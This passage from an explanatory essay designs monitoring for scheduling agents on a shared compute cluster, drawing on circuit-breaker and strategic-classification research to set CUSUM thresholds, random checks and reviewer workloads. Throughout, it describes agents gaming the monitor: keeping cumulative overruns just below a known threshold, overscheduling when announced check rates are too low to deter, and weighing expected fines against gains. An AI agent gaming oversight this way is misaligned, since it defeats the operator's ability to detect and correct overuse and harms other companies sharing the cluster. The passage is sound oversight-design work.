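Economists call this a magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models it as the result of investors who fear being unable to trade during a halt, so they sell as the threshold approaches and make the halt more likely. Data on American index futures from 2013 to 2020 fitted the model, as volatility rose faster when the threshold was closer. But a market that has just fallen 6 per cent would probably be volatile without a circuit breaker too. The American exchanges saw no magnet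 effect in March 2020, and researchers still dispute whether there was one in China.

The cluster could have its own magnet effect. If a CUSUM of 50 triggered complete suspension, an honest agent at 45 might rush to run its urgent jobs and cross the threshold as a result. The cap at 60 avoids most of this because the agent keeps its ordinary allowance. In the marketplace, the seller can keep trading, and in the third regime hurrying gains nothing because every critical action waits for the check.

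*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also proposes a remedy, basing halts on volatility instead of price. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports similar advice from Chen, who wants regulators to look for direct evidence that a market is malfunctioning. For the cluster, that would mean checking the queue as well as the agent's draw.

A hold also has to reach everything it is meant to stop. In March 2020, about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges had to cancel them. American brokers above a certain level of importance now have to test their systems every year. The exchanges must report on every halt within six months and review any fall of more than 5 per cent, even if trading never stopped. The cluster companies would benefit from reviewing near misses too, because an overrun that almost sets off an alarm can help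 show whether the threshold is right.

### Whether to publish the threshold

Publishing a threshold may encourage conduct just below it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated firms that learn from experience under either ambiguous rules or clear, machine-readable ones. Clear rules raised the measure of conduct close to the legal threshold from 0.367 to 0.411. The same measure, based on what the regulator could see, rose much more, from 0.281 to 0.403. With the same enforcement budget, a design meant to resist gaming lowered the measure of actual conduct by 0.032 and reduced harm to consumers. The simulation shows that such behaviour can arise from plausible assumptions, but it does not measure how common the behaviour is among real firms.

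Conduct just below a limit is harmless if the limit is in the right place. An agent that schedules exactly 50 units is complying. But an agent that knows the CUSUM threshold can exceed the limit without triggering the alarm.

Keeping a decision rule secret can also lead to more errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studied decisions such as credit scoring, where applicants can change their data to get a better result. Applicants still try to learn and game a secret rule, and a rule designed for applicants who know it can then make more errors. The paper calls the difference in error the "price of opacity". *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) also found that hiding the rule weakens the worst-case guarantee on the number of mistakes. However, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), which studies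 how much of a rule to reveal, found that full disclosure isn't always best either.

A good middle course for the cluster's operator would be to announce that the CUSUM threshold lies between 40 and 60 and secretly draw a new value from that range after every alarm. An honest agent would trigger a false alarm about every 46 days, compared with 39 at a fixed threshold of 50, and the average detection delay would stay at about ten hours. To be sure of avoiding an alarm, an agent would have to keep its sum below 40.

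Random checks cover what agents can hide from the meter, but whether to announce them depends on how many the operator can run. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that when there are few police, they should tell drivers where they are, because then at least nobody will speed on those roads. When there are many police or fines are high, keeping their locations secret makes drivers obey everywhere. On the cluster, with the fine of 100 from the inspection game, unannounced checks have to cover more than 10 per cent of hours to deter overscheduling. If the operator can check only 5 per cent, random checks won't deter agents that weigh the expected fine against the gain, but announcing which hours will be checked will deter overscheduling during those hours.

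The operator can do better by concentrating its checks. It could pick just under half the days at random, announce them as inspection days, and check slightly more than 10 per cent of the hours on those days without saying which hours. The same budget then deters overscheduling almost half the time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, showed that such crackdowns can be part of the best strategy, and found support in Belgian traffic data.

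Some models in the purchasing experiment of Okamoto and colleagues weighed costs and benefits. Models that do this could work out from a published checking rate of 5 per cent that overscheduling is worth the risk. The companies should therefore publish the limit and the penalties, but announce checking rates only where they are high enough to deter overscheduling.

### How many alarms people can review

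Every regime in the table relies on people to review holds or sanctions. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They recommend concentrating monitoring on the highest-stakes deployments.

A review backlog also makes holds harder to justify. Suppose a hold costs an honest agent 50 an hour and would avert a single loss of 5,000. If a review takes an hour, the hold is justified when the probability of deviation is above about 1 per cent. If it takes eight hours, the cost C rises to 400 and the threshold to 7.4 per cent, so the operator would have to ignore some alarms it could otherwise have acted on.

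Suppose the operator runs a hundred clusters with 2,000 honest agents, and a reviewer can handle 12 alarms a day at half an hour each. The hourly alarm at 70 would produce about 1,100 false alarms a day and occupy 91 reviewers. The CUSUM with a threshold of 50 would produce about 51 and need five reviewers. With only one reviewer, the threshold would have to rise to about 70. Each overrun of 10 units would then last four hours longer, and the other companies would lose another 120. If the companies opened their job logs and this halved the random variation, one reviewer could handle the same number of agents with an average delay of about four hours instead of fourteen.
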